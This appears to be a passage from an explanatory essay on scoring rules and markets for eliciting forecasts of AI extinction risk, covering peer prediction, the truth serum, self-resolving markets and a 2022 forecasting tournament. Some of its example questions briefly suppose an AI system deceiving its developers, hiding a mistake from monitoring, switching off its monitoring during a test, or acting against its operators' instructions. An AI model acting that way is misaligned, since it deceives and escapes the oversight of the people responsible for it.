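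The organizer can also pay for effort. In the original example, a forecaster who answers "calm" without examining the system should expect a score of −0.71. Examining it raises her expected score by about 0.04 points, so if the work costs her $50, the organizer would have to pay at least $1,200 a point to make it worthwhile. Miller and colleagues point out that the organizer can multiply all the payments or add a fixed sum without making it profitable to lie.

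However, the forecasters can earn more by ignoring the evidence. If both always say "calm", the organizer always records a 64.5% forecast that the other will say "calm", and the other always does. Each forecaster then earns −0.44, instead of −0.67 for answering honestly. Neither has a reason to depart from this uninformative equilibrium, since answering "alarming" alone would earn her −0.84. If both always said "alarming", each would earn −0.57, which is also more than honest forecasters earn.

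The organizer also has to know the 30%, 80% and 30% in advance. He might estimate them from past reviews if the product is familiar, but he would have to guess for a new kind of AI system.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which avoids the need for these numbers by asking people for two things. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. The organizer then pays her a bonus of

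log(actual share who chose her answer / geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it)

If 30% of the group chose "alarming" and everyone predicted 20%, each person who chose it gets ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41 points. The other 70% chose "calm", but everyone predicted 80%, so each of them loses 0.13 points. The organizer also scores the predictions with a log rule, and everyone loses 0.03 points for predicting 20% instead of 30%. If the organizer gives the two parts equal weight, the group's scores add up to zero.

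Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use a survey about cheating on taxes to explain why surprisingly common answers should be honest ones. People who have cheated tend to think cheating is more common than honest taxpayers do. A cheat therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group's average prediction, because that average includes the honest taxpayers' lower guesses.

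The same reasoning applies to the AI system if a large group of forecasters examines it. Someone with alarming evidence expects 57% of the group to have found alarming evidence too. She also expects the people with calm evidence to predict only 35%, so she expects the average prediction to be below 57%. If everyone else is honest, her expected bonuses are as follows.

| What she found | Expected bonus for "alarming" | Expected bonus for "calm" |
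|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence | +0.09 | −0.36 |
| Calm evidence | −0.23 | +0.09 |

The organizer can calculate the bonuses without knowing the prior probability of danger or how reliable the evidence is, but the forecasters still need to agree on both.

The method still has an uninformative equilibrium. If everyone answers "calm" and predicts that everyone else will too, all the scores are zero, which is also what an honest group earns on average. The method also needs a fairly large group. In Lehmann's example, a reviewer thinks 1 in 16 colleagues will recommend a paper, so the organizer needs at least 16 answers before the actual share can match her prediction. Other researchers have since designed versions that work with three people.

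A truth serum question must also have a fixed list of answers. An organizer who wanted a probability of extinction would have to offer ranges, such as "below 0.1%" and "0.1% to 1%", and the scores for neighboring ranges may make little sense. Lehmann found this in a study of long-term energy prices. An expert who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11–25% would have received a high score, as would one who predicted 51% or more, but an expert who predicted 26–50% would have lost points.

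Prelec and his co-authors later used the same two questions to choose between answers. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that more people gave than the group predicted, even if most people gave another one. If 40% of forecasters say that an AI system is deceiving its developers, but on average they predicted that 25% would, the rule selects "yes". The reasoning is that people with inside knowledge know that others lack it, so they answer "yes" while predicting that few will agree. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that ordinary confidence ratings don't show whether people think their information is unique.

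Hanson notes in his blog post *Surprising Popularity* that the rule can apply to almost any topic, since the organizers never have to learn the truth. According to Lehmann, it was right more often than majority voting in the original study, but other researchers found no significant improvement over majority voting, or little improvement over simple alternatives. The rule can't help if nobody in the group has relevant knowledge.

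### Pairing a long-run claim with a short-run question

Choice matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec and others proposed in 2019, uses a question that will resolve to reward honesty about one that won't. For example, the organizer might ask these two questions:

1. Is the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 above 1%?
2. What is the probability that an AI system will cause over $1 billion of damage in 2027 by acting against its operators' instructions?

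He puts everyone who answered "yes" to the first question in one group and everyone who answered "no" in another. After 2027, he pays each person partly for her own accuracy on the second question and partly for the average accuracy of the others in her group. Her answer about extinction therefore determines which other people's forecasts affect her pay.

Suppose she thinks the extinction risk is above 1% and gives 18% to the damage question. She expects the "yes" group to say 20% and the "no" group to say 2%. By her estimate, the "yes" group's expected Brier score is worse than the best possible by 0.02², or 0.0004, and the "no" group's by 0.16², or 0.0256. If half of her pay depends on her group, she expects a false "no" to reduce her pay by 0.0126 points.

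The method solves the problem of paying people after extinction, because payment is due in 2028. But it depends on people believing that the two answers are correlated. A forecaster might put the extinction risk at 20% but expect the catastrophe to come suddenly, with no smaller disasters first. She would give the damage question a low probability, and could earn more by saying she thinks extinction is unlikely.

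Lehmann describes a study with such a mismatch. Zawojska and Krawczyk asked people in Warsaw how much they would pay for new solar panels, and paired this with a decision about donating to reforestation. In a survey, only 54% of people thought that those who would pay more for the panels would also give more to reforestation, and 25% thought they would give less. Choice matching raised the amounts participants said they would pay for the panels, but the researchers could not tell whether these answers were more honest. It also made participants less likely to say that they understood the task.

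### Using many questions to penalize empty agreement

If forecasters answer many similar questions, the organizer can avoid rewarding those who give the same answer every time. In correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues proposed in 2016, the organizer picks two questions at random. A forecaster gains a point if her answer to the first question matches another forecaster's answer to that question. She loses a point if her answer to the first question matches the other forecaster's answer to the second. Two forecasters who always say "calm" each gain one point and lose one, so they score zero.

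The table shows how this works if two forecasters review many AI systems like the one above. In the last row, both ignore the evidence and answer "alarming" for every system from certain companies, which together make half the systems.

| What both forecasters do | Matches on the same system | Matches on different systems | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 61% | 50.5% | 0.105 |
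| Always say "calm" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answer by tossing separate coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Answer by company | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The last strategy earns almost five times as much as honesty. The usual theory rules it out by assuming that a forecaster's answer about a system depends only on her evidence about that system, and that she uses the same strategy for every system. If forecasters know which company made each system, they could easily start judging the company instead of the system, even without agreeing to cheat.

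The theory also requires the questions to be alike. In the standard setting, as described in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025), each question is an independent draw from the same source. When there are more than two possible answers, the organizer also has to know or estimate which pairs of answers occur together more often than by chance. These conditions might roughly hold when auditors check 100 AI systems for deception, but they don't hold for extinction by 2100, because there is only one such question. Adding questions about asteroids and pandemics would not help much, since forecasters would agree on those for reasons everyone already knows.

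Until recently, it was unclear how many questions an organizer needs. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies payment rules that never reward a forecaster for distorting her answers, whatever the true relationship between the forecasters' evidence, and that pay nothing on average when two people's answers are unrelated. With three or fewer shared questions, the only such rule always pays zero on average. With four or five yes-or-no questions, there is exactly one that does not, apart from changes of scale, and with six or more there are others.

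The unique rule comes from the determinant of the table of joint answers. For honest forecasters in the example, both say "alarming" 25.5% of the time, both say "calm" 35.5% of the time, and each of the two kinds of disagreement occurs 19.5% of the time. The determinant is

0.255 × 0.355 − 0.195 × 0.195 = 0.0525

The average payment is proportional to the square of the determinant, which is zero if either forecaster ignores her evidence. Four questions are enough to make the payment right on average, but any single payment will depend mostly on luck. Aznag and colleagues also found a rule that needs fewer than three questions on average, although the organizer can't know in advance how many he will have to ask.

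AI forecasters may make peers unnecessary. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, proposes running one AI system repeatedly on the same task and comparing its answers with those it gives on other tasks. The number of runs required is random and has no upper limit. A system that misread the evidence in the same way every time would still score well, because the method measures how much its answers depend on the task, not whether they are right.

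### When people care about more than their average score

Most of these guarantees apply to average scores, but organizers often give a fixed bonus to people whose scores pass some threshold. This can make lying profitable even under a rule that rewards honesty on average. One such rule, the peer truth serum, gives more points for matching on a rare answer. In the running example, forecasters who match on "alarming" each get 1/0.45, or 2.22 points, while those who match on "calm" each get 1/0.55, or 1.82.

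Against an honest peer, an honest forecaster earns 1.21 points on average, and one who always says "alarming" earns 1.00. But if the organizer pays a bonus only for scores above 2, the honest forecaster has a 25.5% chance of getting it, while the one who always says "alarming" has a 45% chance.

Zhang and colleagues want rules under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score, which would make it the best choice for anyone who prefers higher scores. They found that no existing rule did this without strong assumptions. A simple remedy, which Miller and colleagues had suggested for people who dislike risk, is a lottery like the one for forecasting contests, in which the score determines the chance of winning a prize. If 2.22 points guarantees the prize, honesty gives a 55% chance of winning and always saying "alarming" gives 45%.

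As in those contests, the lottery adds luck. Zhang and colleagues reduce it by dividing the questions into batches and holding a draw for each. They also propose a rule called enforced agreement, in which the organizer decides beforehand how many times each answer should appear. If a forecaster says "calm" too often, the organizer changes some of those answers at random, so the forecaster gains nothing by overusing the popular answer. In most of their tests with two possible answers, scores under this rule responded more strongly to effort, relative to luck, than scores under the other rules that met their standard. The rule does not meet that standard when there are three or more possible answers.

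In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) achieve the same kind of guarantee for rankings. People rank a set of items, and the organizer pays them for each pair they order the same way as a randomly chosen peer. Honesty is the best choice even for someone who dislikes risk, as long as her honest ordering of any two items is more likely to agree with her peer's than to disagree.

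This could suit an organizer who wants to know which of ten AI systems is most dangerous. But the proof assumes that nobody has a reason to rank one item above another before seeing the evidence. If one company's systems have a bad reputation, a forecaster who finds them safe may still earn more by ranking them as dangerous. And a ranking alone doesn't show whether the most dangerous system has a 0.1% or a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

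### What people did in experiments

Lehmann's review describes the first experimental test of peer prediction, which Gao and colleagues ran in 2014. Workers from an online labor platform played a simple version many times. Each received one of two signals, chose one of two reports and could see what every combination of reports would pay. They soon began coordinating on dishonest reports that paid more. Workers paid a fixed amount were more honest.

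This shows that the better-paying uninformative equilibrium is a practical problem. However, the experiment was a harder test of peer prediction than a forecasting tournament would be, because the workers had many rounds to learn to coordinate. They also received their signals without having to work for them, so the experiment couldn't test whether the payment rule makes people work harder. Mandal and colleagues later tried to test peer prediction for long-term forecasting, but all their groups forecast worse than random guessing.

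The truth serum has done better. Weaver and Prelec showed people lists of names and terms and asked which ones they recognized. A third of the items did not exist, so claiming to recognize them suggested dishonesty or carelessness. Some participants earned an extra 10 cents in the first experiment, and 25 cents in the second, for every item they claimed to recognize. The table shows the share of items people claimed to recognize.

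| Items | No special incentive | Paid to claim more | Truth serum | Truth serum and paid to claim more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, first experiment (133 people) | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Invented, second experiment (117 people) | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |
| Real, first experiment | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| Real, second experiment | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |

The truth serum almost eliminated the effect of the payments for exaggerating. In another experiment, people who answered a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings to a good cause, while people who had to make the donation gave 44%. People who answered the hypothetical question with the truth serum said 47%.

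Most participants did not know how the truth serum worked. In the first experiment, the researchers told them that the scores rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented the method and published it in *Science*. People may have been honest simply because they believed this. Lehmann calls giving such assurances the "intimidation method" and finds that most tests of the truth serum have really tested this method. It works fairly well, at least in a study where people reported their own coin tosses and dice rolls. Telling them that honesty would be rewarded reduced cheating, and also showing them their scores made little further difference.

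If an organizer tells a panel of AI experts that honesty will give them the best expected score, that might be false. It is true only if the other experts are honest and the method's assumptions hold, and the organizer can't promise either. Experts who looked up the method would discover this, and might then trust the organizer's other instructions less.

Weaver and Prelec ran one experiment that avoids the problem. They showed 27 people a payment after each answer, without any explanation. Over the whole survey, these participants claimed to recognize 19% of the invented items, which is between the rates for the two groups without extra payments in the second experiment. But they claimed to recognize fewer as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the payments. People could not learn this way from a single question about extinction.

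The truth serum can reward lies if enough people tell them. In the first experiment, the researchers calculated truth serum scores for people they had paid only to exaggerate, and in that group claiming to recognize an invented item scored better than denying it. Better incentives also can't correct a mistake that most people share. In the second experiment, 54% of the truth serum group claimed to recognize "interjunction", an invented term that resembles "interjection", and they were probably sincere.

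The clearest evidence that a payment rule itself makes a difference comes from peer betting, which builds on Baillon's Bayesian market. In that market, people buy or sell a ticket that pays the share of participants who choose to buy. If the organizer asked about the AI system and set the price at 45 cents, a forecaster with alarming evidence would buy, expecting the ticket to pay 57 cents, and one with reassuring evidence would sell, expecting it to pay 35 cents.

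Baillon, Peker and van der Zee explained the payments in full to their participants and did not suggest that honesty would pay. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of colored marbles was the right one, and could draw a marble from it only by doing an extra unpaid task. Those who bet on the true answer did the most extra tasks, those who bet on their peers' answers did fewer, and those with fixed pay did the fewest. The extra work led to more accurate answers. In a second study, peer betting increased the number of people who admitted to breaking infectious disease guidelines by 10%, but participants understood it less well than a plain survey. A separate study of the closely related Bayesian market found no effect on honesty.

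A bet of this kind gives only a yes-or-no answer. Lehmann considers asking people whether the chance of a major AI crisis this century is at least 1%, then at least 2%, and so on up to 100%. This would produce a probability, but he thinks it would be too tiring to be practical.

Like proxy scores, other peer scores can help an organizer decide whose forecasts to use. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang and colleagues used past forecasting data to rank forecasters by five kinds of peer score, including proxy scores and correlated agreement, then discarded the bottom 90%. Combining the remaining forecasts slightly improved accuracy in many of the datasets, and all five scores worked about equally well. Like the earlier tests of proxy scores, this test gives little evidence of how people would behave if their pay depended on the scores.

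Lehmann concludes that none of these methods is ready for use in science, policy or business. He thinks researchers should compare them with simply asking people what they believe, which often works well. For AI risk, simply asking would be hard to improve on, because many experts care about the subject and have little to gain from lying in an anonymous survey.

### When experts read the same evidence differently

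Peer prediction works in the running example because everyone starts at 30% and agrees on what alarming evidence means. AI experts start from different probabilities and disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose the organizer uses the original numbers, but one forecaster starts with a different probability of high danger. She still agrees about how often alarming evidence appears and expects the other forecaster to be honest. Under the log score, she does best by saying "alarming" only if she thinks there is more than a 46% chance that the other forecaster will say it too.

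| Her starting probability of high danger | Best answer after alarming evidence | Best answer after calm evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | "Calm" | "Calm" |
| 15% to 62% | "Alarming" | "Calm" |
| Above 62% | "Alarming" | "Alarming" |

A committed sceptic and a very worried expert would each stick to their own answer whatever they found. The organizer would learn only which side each had been on before seeing the evidence, and nothing about the system. He could use different numbers for each person, but he would first need their honest starting probabilities.

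Experts may also disagree about whether a finding is alarming. If a company's monitoring catches an AI system hiding a mistake, one expert may see evidence that such systems deceive people, and another may see evidence that monitoring works. In the extreme case, experts split into two equal camps, and whatever alarms one camp reassures the other. A forecaster then matches a random peer 50% of the time, whether they judge the same system or different ones, so correlated agreement does not reward her for honesty. If the organizer paired her only with members of her own camp, he would be rewarding her for reading the evidence as they do.

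The truth serum can still work despite some disagreement, as long as people who hold a view expect it to be more common than the group predicts. Weaver and Prelec cite a study that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than those who refused, and dozens of later studies found the same pattern.

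It might not hold for AI risk, where people on both sides can feel outnumbered. A sceptic might think that 80% of a panel is worried about extinction, and expect the worried members to predict an even split and her fellow sceptics to predict 80%. She would then expect a bonus of 0.38 points if she pretends to be worried and a loss of 0.73 if she is honest. Published surveys can also eliminate the bonus. If everyone on the panel knows from a survey that exactly 30% of its members are worried, they will all predict 30%, and both answers will earn a bonus of zero.

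An organizer can look for these problems before paying anyone, by asking the panel for answers and predictions and checking whether worried people predict more worry than sceptics do. Under the full theory, people who give the same answer should also make the same prediction. Lehmann says no study has reported checking whether people's priors match, although the truth serum makes this easy. Weaver and Prelec themselves doubt that people have a prior separate from their own opinion, and note that the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably.

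Some newer methods do not need a common prior. Lehmann describes one by Baillon and Xu that uses simple bets. It does not require people who receive the same information to agree, but it works only for yes-or-no answers and is harder to explain than a Bayesian market. Other such methods require each person to answer several questions.

It may be easier to ask about the evidence. Experts with very different views about extinction could agree on whether an AI system switched off its monitoring during a test, and the people who ran the test might be the only ones who know. Peer prediction suits such a question much better than one about 2100. The organizer would still have to find out how much the answer should change anyone's credence in extinction.

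## Markets that settle on their own final forecast

In a self-resolving market, the forecasters work out what the evidence implies about extinction, which an organizer who pays only for evidence has to do himself. Each forecaster sees the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and reports a new probability, and the organizer pays her according to the final forecast. Lehmann considers the word "market" misleading, because participants deal only with the organizer and the scheme is closer to peer prediction with forecasters taking turns.

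### How the market works

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed a design that works as follows:

1. The organizer publishes a starting forecast.
2. A forecaster looks at all the reports so far and gives her own probability. She takes part only once.
3. The organizer stops the market with a small fixed probability, α. Otherwise the next forecaster takes her turn.
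4. When the market stops, the last k forecasters each get a flat fee. The organizer pays everyone before them for moving the forecast toward the final one.

If a forecaster changes the forecast from q₀ to q and the final forecast is r, her payment is

r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

This is how much her report would improve the log score on average if r were the true probability. A forecaster who moves the forecast from 5% to 10% gains 0.036 points if the market ends at 12% and loses 0.032 if it ends at 3%. Anyone who repeats the previous forecast scores zero, so forecasters score lower in an uninformative equilibrium than they would by reporting honestly.

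If the market starts at 50%, the organizer's scored payments total at most 0.69 points, however many people take part. This limit depends on scoring everyone against the same final report. If he scored each person against someone an even number of places later, participants could alternate between 0% and 100%. Each person's report would then exactly match the one she was scored against, while the report before hers would be completely wrong by that standard, so her payment under the formula would be infinite.

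### Two reasons to misreport

Suppose a market gives a 5% probability that an AI model is deceiving its developers. Each forecaster finds either alarming or reassuring evidence, which is correct 80% of the time. Alarming evidence multiplies the odds of deception by four, which raises the forecast to 17%. Reassuring evidence divides the odds by four, which lowers the forecast to 1.3%.

A forecaster with calm evidence expects to earn 0.02 points if she reports 1.3%. But if she claims to have found alarming evidence, and the final forecaster believes her and knows nothing more, the market ends at 17% and she earns 0.10 points. She earns more by moving the final forecast further, and a false alarm moves it further than the truth does. Srinivasan and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a forecaster's evidence should move the market from 50% to 49%, but she could pretend to have evidence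 that justifies 99%. If later forecasters know almost nothing, she earns about 0.64 points by lying and almost nothing by being honest.

The organizer could prevent this by running two separate markets and scoring each against the other's final forecast. The final forecaster would then never see the false report, but forecasters would have a reason to hedge toward the prior, as they do under reciprocal scoring. For example, someone with alarming evidence might believe the probability is 17% but report a lower number because they expect the other market to end lower.

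Both problems shrink as the final forecaster gains independent evidence that the earlier forecaster doesn't have. The table shows this for the market at 5%.

| Extra signals the final forecaster has | Expected payment for a false alarm (honesty pays 0.02) | Best report in separate markets for someone who believes 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.00 | 8% |
| 5 | −0.07 | 13% |
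| 10 | −0.11 | 16% |
| 21 | −0.12 | 17% |

Someone who raises a false alarm expects most later evidence to be reassuring. The more such evidence arrives, the further the final forecast will fall below her report. In separate markets, more evidence brings the other market's final forecast closer to the truth, so predicting that forecast becomes almost the same as predicting the truth.

Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a single market because two markets would each collect only half the information. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee, so everyone whose pay depends on the final forecast has at least k forecasters after her.

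### How many later forecasters are enough

Theorem 1 limits how far a forecaster's expectation of the final forecast can be from her own credence. If Δ is the gap between them, then

|Δ| ≤ ¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here η is the smallest probability that any forecaster has of making any particular finding, whether the claim is true or false. With evidence that is right 80% of the time, η is 0.2. The other quantity, δ, measures how well the evidence separates true claims from false ones. To find it, multiply each finding's probability if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, take the square roots, add them up and subtract the total from 1. For this evidence the total is √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8, so δ is also 0.2. The bound becomes

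|Δ| ≤ 0.9375 × 0.8ᵏ

The distortion is at most 1.08 percentage points with 20 later signals and at most 0.86 with 21, so 21 are enough to keep it below one point. Fewer may be enough, because the actual distortion can be well below the bound. In the false-alarm example with ten later signals, the distortion is about one point and the bound is ten.

A distortion of one percentage point is still large for a claim whose probability may be 0.1%. The organizer needs 31 later signals to guarantee a distortion below a tenth of a point, and 41 to guarantee one below a hundredth of a point.

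Theorem 1 does not rule out that a forecaster could gain slightly from a small lie. Theorem 2 gives a number of later signals beyond which every lie loses money. This works because later forecasters know what she could have found. She can't pass off 17% as 16% if no possible finding would lead to 16%. She can only claim to have made a different finding, and with enough later signals that costs her more than she could gain. More signals are needed when two possible findings have nearly the same implications, because claiming one instead of the other is then a smaller lie and costs her less.

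With the 80% signals and a starting forecast of 50%, Theorem 2 requires nine later signals. Theorem 4, a version for the market payment above, requires six for any current forecast. However, one step of its proof holds only while forecasts stay between η and 1 − η, which are 20% and 80% here. Calculating the payments directly gives the following numbers.

| Forecast before she reports | Later signals needed for honesty to pay best |
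|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 5% | 2 |
| 1% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.01% | 9 |

With a prior of 0.01%, six later signals are too few to stop a forecaster with reassuring evidence from earning more by raising a false alarm. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that incentives can change steeply near 0% and 100%, but they see little practical need for forecasts when the prior is so strong. Extinction is an exception, because much of the disagreement is about whether the risk is nearer 0.01% or 10%.

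The organizer also needs many participants. For about 30 scored forecasters and 21 on a flat fee, Srinivasan and colleagues' rule gives an α of 1/51, or about 2%. Even then, there is a 34% chance that the market stops within the first 21 reports and nobody is scored.

### Why AI risk strains the assumptions

The theorems assume that forecasters share a prior, that no one's evidence is too weak, and that their evidence is independent given the truth. Independence means that once you know whether the claim is true, knowing one forecaster's evidence doesn't help you predict another's.

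People who forecast AI risk have often read the same papers. If 21 later forecasters draw on only three sources, the final forecaster has three extra signals instead of 21, and the bound on the distortion rises from less than one percentage point to 48 points. Forecasters may also count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose five people in turn read one alarming paper that justifies multiplying the odds by four, and each assumes that the earlier reports don't reflect it. They will push the forecast from 5% to 98%, although the paper justifies only 17%. The payment rule would reward the first of them for moving the forecast toward its final value.

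Even separate experiments may not be independent in the required sense, because most evidence about AI risk concerns an intermediate factor, such as how hard advanced AI is to control. If control is hard but humanity survives anyway, many forecasters will still have found alarming evidence. This problem may be manageable, because if the findings are independent given how hard control is, later forecasters can learn how hard it is and report the risk that implies, which is a reasonable standard for scoring earlier forecasts. Shared sources are harder to deal with, since a forecaster who sees only a list of probabilities can't tell which papers they are based on.

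*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by having participants submit evidence as well as forecasts. The market can stop after collecting a set number of items of evidence and choose its answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the share of items supporting each answer. The paper's main example is deciding which language model is better at a task, where an item is a test question that each model gets right or wrong.

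For extinction, counting items of evidence would be a poor substitute for judging them. If 80% of the items supported "yes", the market's chance of settling on "yes" could be 65% or 99.8%, depending on a setting the organizer chooses. Participants would be forecasting that chance instead of the risk of extinction. But publishing the evidence would still help later forecasters avoid counting it twice.

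Weak evidence is a problem even if it is independent. If everyone's evidence is right only 60% of the time, the organizer needs 149 later signals to keep the distortion below one percentage point. The number rises to 223 if one forecaster may have evidence that is right 80% of the time, perhaps because she works at an AI company, while everyone else's is still right 60% of the time.

The least realistic assumption is that all participants share a prior. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes a market with two groups, each with its own shared prior. If the final forecaster comes from one group, the organizer pays the other group according to a prior it rejects, so each group has to take the other's prior into account. Suppose the two groups were the worried participants and sceptics described earlier, at 25% and 0.1% for extinction by 2100, and neither would change its mind. A forecaster who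 thought the last report was equally likely to come from either group would do best to report 13%, a figure that neither group believes. If four-fifths of the participants were worried, she would report 20%, so the forecast would depend mainly on whom the organizer had invited.

The final forecaster's report also determines everyone else's pay. If a tenth of the participants want to push the forecast toward 50%, there is a one-in-ten chance that the final forecaster is one of them. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend averaging several final reports, which limits any one person's influence but does not remove a bias that many participants share.

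### Experiments with simpler markets

Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their design on people, but they call for such tests. The existing experiments used simpler markets, in which people could usually trade repeatedly and the closing price or something similar determined what their tickets were worth. The obvious worry is that traders will try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be, as in the beauty contest described by the economist John Maynard Keynes.

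The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij thinks this worry may be exaggerated. His "face value" hypothesis is that traders need something to coordinate on, and the question itself is the only thing they can all be expected to notice. On this view, they will answer it as if the market were going to settle on the truth.

*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) reports a test of this kind of market with six people. In each of ten rounds, the participants estimated the share of black balls in an imaginary urn. Three of them traded in a market that would settle on the true share, and the other three in one that would settle on its own closing price. They received information about five random draws, one a minute, and did not know when the market would close, so nobody could safely wait until the last moment to move the price.

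The self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Almost all the difference came from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% when the true share was 28%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that the sample was far too small to establish that the two kinds of market are equally accurate. They asked participants afterwards how each market had paid them, and only four of the six clearly understood the difference. The instructions had also described the closing price as the market's judgment of the probability, which may have encouraged people to answer the question as asked.

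Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in a later paper also called *Self-resolving information markets*, again compared matched pairs of markets. Prices were significantly more correlated within matched pairs than within random pairs, and the two kinds of market were about equally accurate on average. The accuracy result is more important, because two markets on the same question should move together more than unrelated markets do, even if one is biased.

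The earlier *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation*, by Slamka, Jank and Skiera (2012), compared three methods of paying traders without using an outcome. Companies had used these methods to evaluate ideas for new products. All three produced forecasts almost as accurate as those of an ordinary market. Prices and trading volumes were also similar, except in the last few hours of trading. Traders have the most to gain from moving the closing price in those hours, so this difference suggests that a predictable closing time is risky.

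Lehmann describes a market in which psychologists predicted whether published findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders according to the final prices, and none of the psychologists objected. The market correctly predicted the results for 75% of the findings, but this doesn't show how well a market that settles on its own final forecast works, because the traders had expected the real results to determine their pay.

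These studies give some reason to think that people will answer the question asked when they have fresh evidence and no strong views. An urn is a very favorable case. Anyone trading on AI extinction will also have seen well-known figures, such as the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers, and could expect others to settle on one of them. Lehmann objects that such a market is a bubble, because nothing outside it determines what a ticket is worth.

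*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a variation in which experts trade with play money and share their evidence in a chat. A random draw then settles the market, so a closing price of 5% gives "yes" a 5% chance of winning. The paper argues that experts can easily reach an equilibrium in which they share what they know and trade as if the truth would settle the market. This argument relies partly on informal reasoning from data on a conventional market, and the draw itself does nothing to tie the price to the truth.

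### Public markets on AI extinction

Public markets on AI extinction are normally meant to settle on the actual outcome, but their prices can have the same weakness. Since nobody can collect on a $1 ticket that pays out if AI causes extinction by 2100, a trader would buy one for 5 cents only if she expected to sell it for more. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the price would have to rise at that rate too, reaching about 91 cents by 2100.

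People who think the price is too high have little reason to correct it. To bet against extinction when the price is 5 cents, a trader has to tie up 95 cents until 2100 for a profit of 5 cents, a return of about 0.07% a year. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the bet would be worth holding to the end only if the price were above 94 cents, even if she were certain that humanity would survive. Below that price, a trader's profit depends almost entirely on what other people will pay later.

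Markets could make waiting for a payout more attractive by paying interest on bets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) tests this idea in an experiment where ten participants trade on an event two years away. Interest would help people who bet on survival, but those who bet on extinction would still never collect.

On Manifold, traders use a play currency called mana. Research cited by Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams found that play-money markets on politics and sports were as accurate as real-money ones, but events settle those markets fairly soon. The LessWrong post *scrooge mcduck's shortform* describes Manifold's extinction markets as more like opinion polls. Traders lose little by using mana to express a view, so the prices may reflect sincere views, but they mostly depend on who happened to take part.

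Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* tries to avoid the problem by polling experts in 2100 on what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. This resembles a self-resolving market whose final forecaster has another 77 years of evidence. However, the experts will know that humanity survived, which could make them underestimate how dangerous things looked in 2023. One trader also asked what should happen if the market's creator dies before 2100. The price was 38%, but only 17 people had traded.

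A market that can settle only after extinction gives people even less reason to correct mistakes. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had nine traders and prices of 55% for Anthropic, 48% for OpenAI and 35% for Google DeepMind. Its main rule is to choose the organization whose system was most responsible, yet the prices of the 13 listed answers total 365%. *AI Doom Markets*, a post that lists several such markets, calls the probabilities in one of them "meaningless" because nobody has traded in it yet.

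## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has been the one large trial of reciprocal scoring on AI extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources, and part of their pay depended on how well they predicted one another's forecasts.

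The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.) *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the 2023 working paper by Karger and his co-authors, reports that 32 of the experts specialized in AI. The rest worked on biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run risks in general.

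Everyone estimated the chance of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered at least some of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger describes four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
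3. The organizers combined these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own once more.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

### What the organizers paid for

For the short-run questions, the organizers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. They didn't think a payment due in 2100 would motivate anyone, so for the long-run questions they asked each participant for three numbers.

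| Number | Did it affect her pay? |
|---|---|
| Her own probability | No |
| Her prediction of the superforecasters' answer | Yes |
| Her prediction of the answer from experts on the subject | Yes |

Teammates also voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the organizers gave the winners cash prizes.

Only the long-run predictions of other people's answers were incentivized, although Hadshar applies the term to the long-run forecasts as a whole. The tournament's well-known medians come from participants' own probabilities, which earned them nothing. A participant with unusual evidence therefore had no financial reason to move her own probability toward the consensus, and no direct financial reason to make it accurate. However, predicting the answers of two well-informed groups would have required much of the same work.

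### Estimates of AI risk

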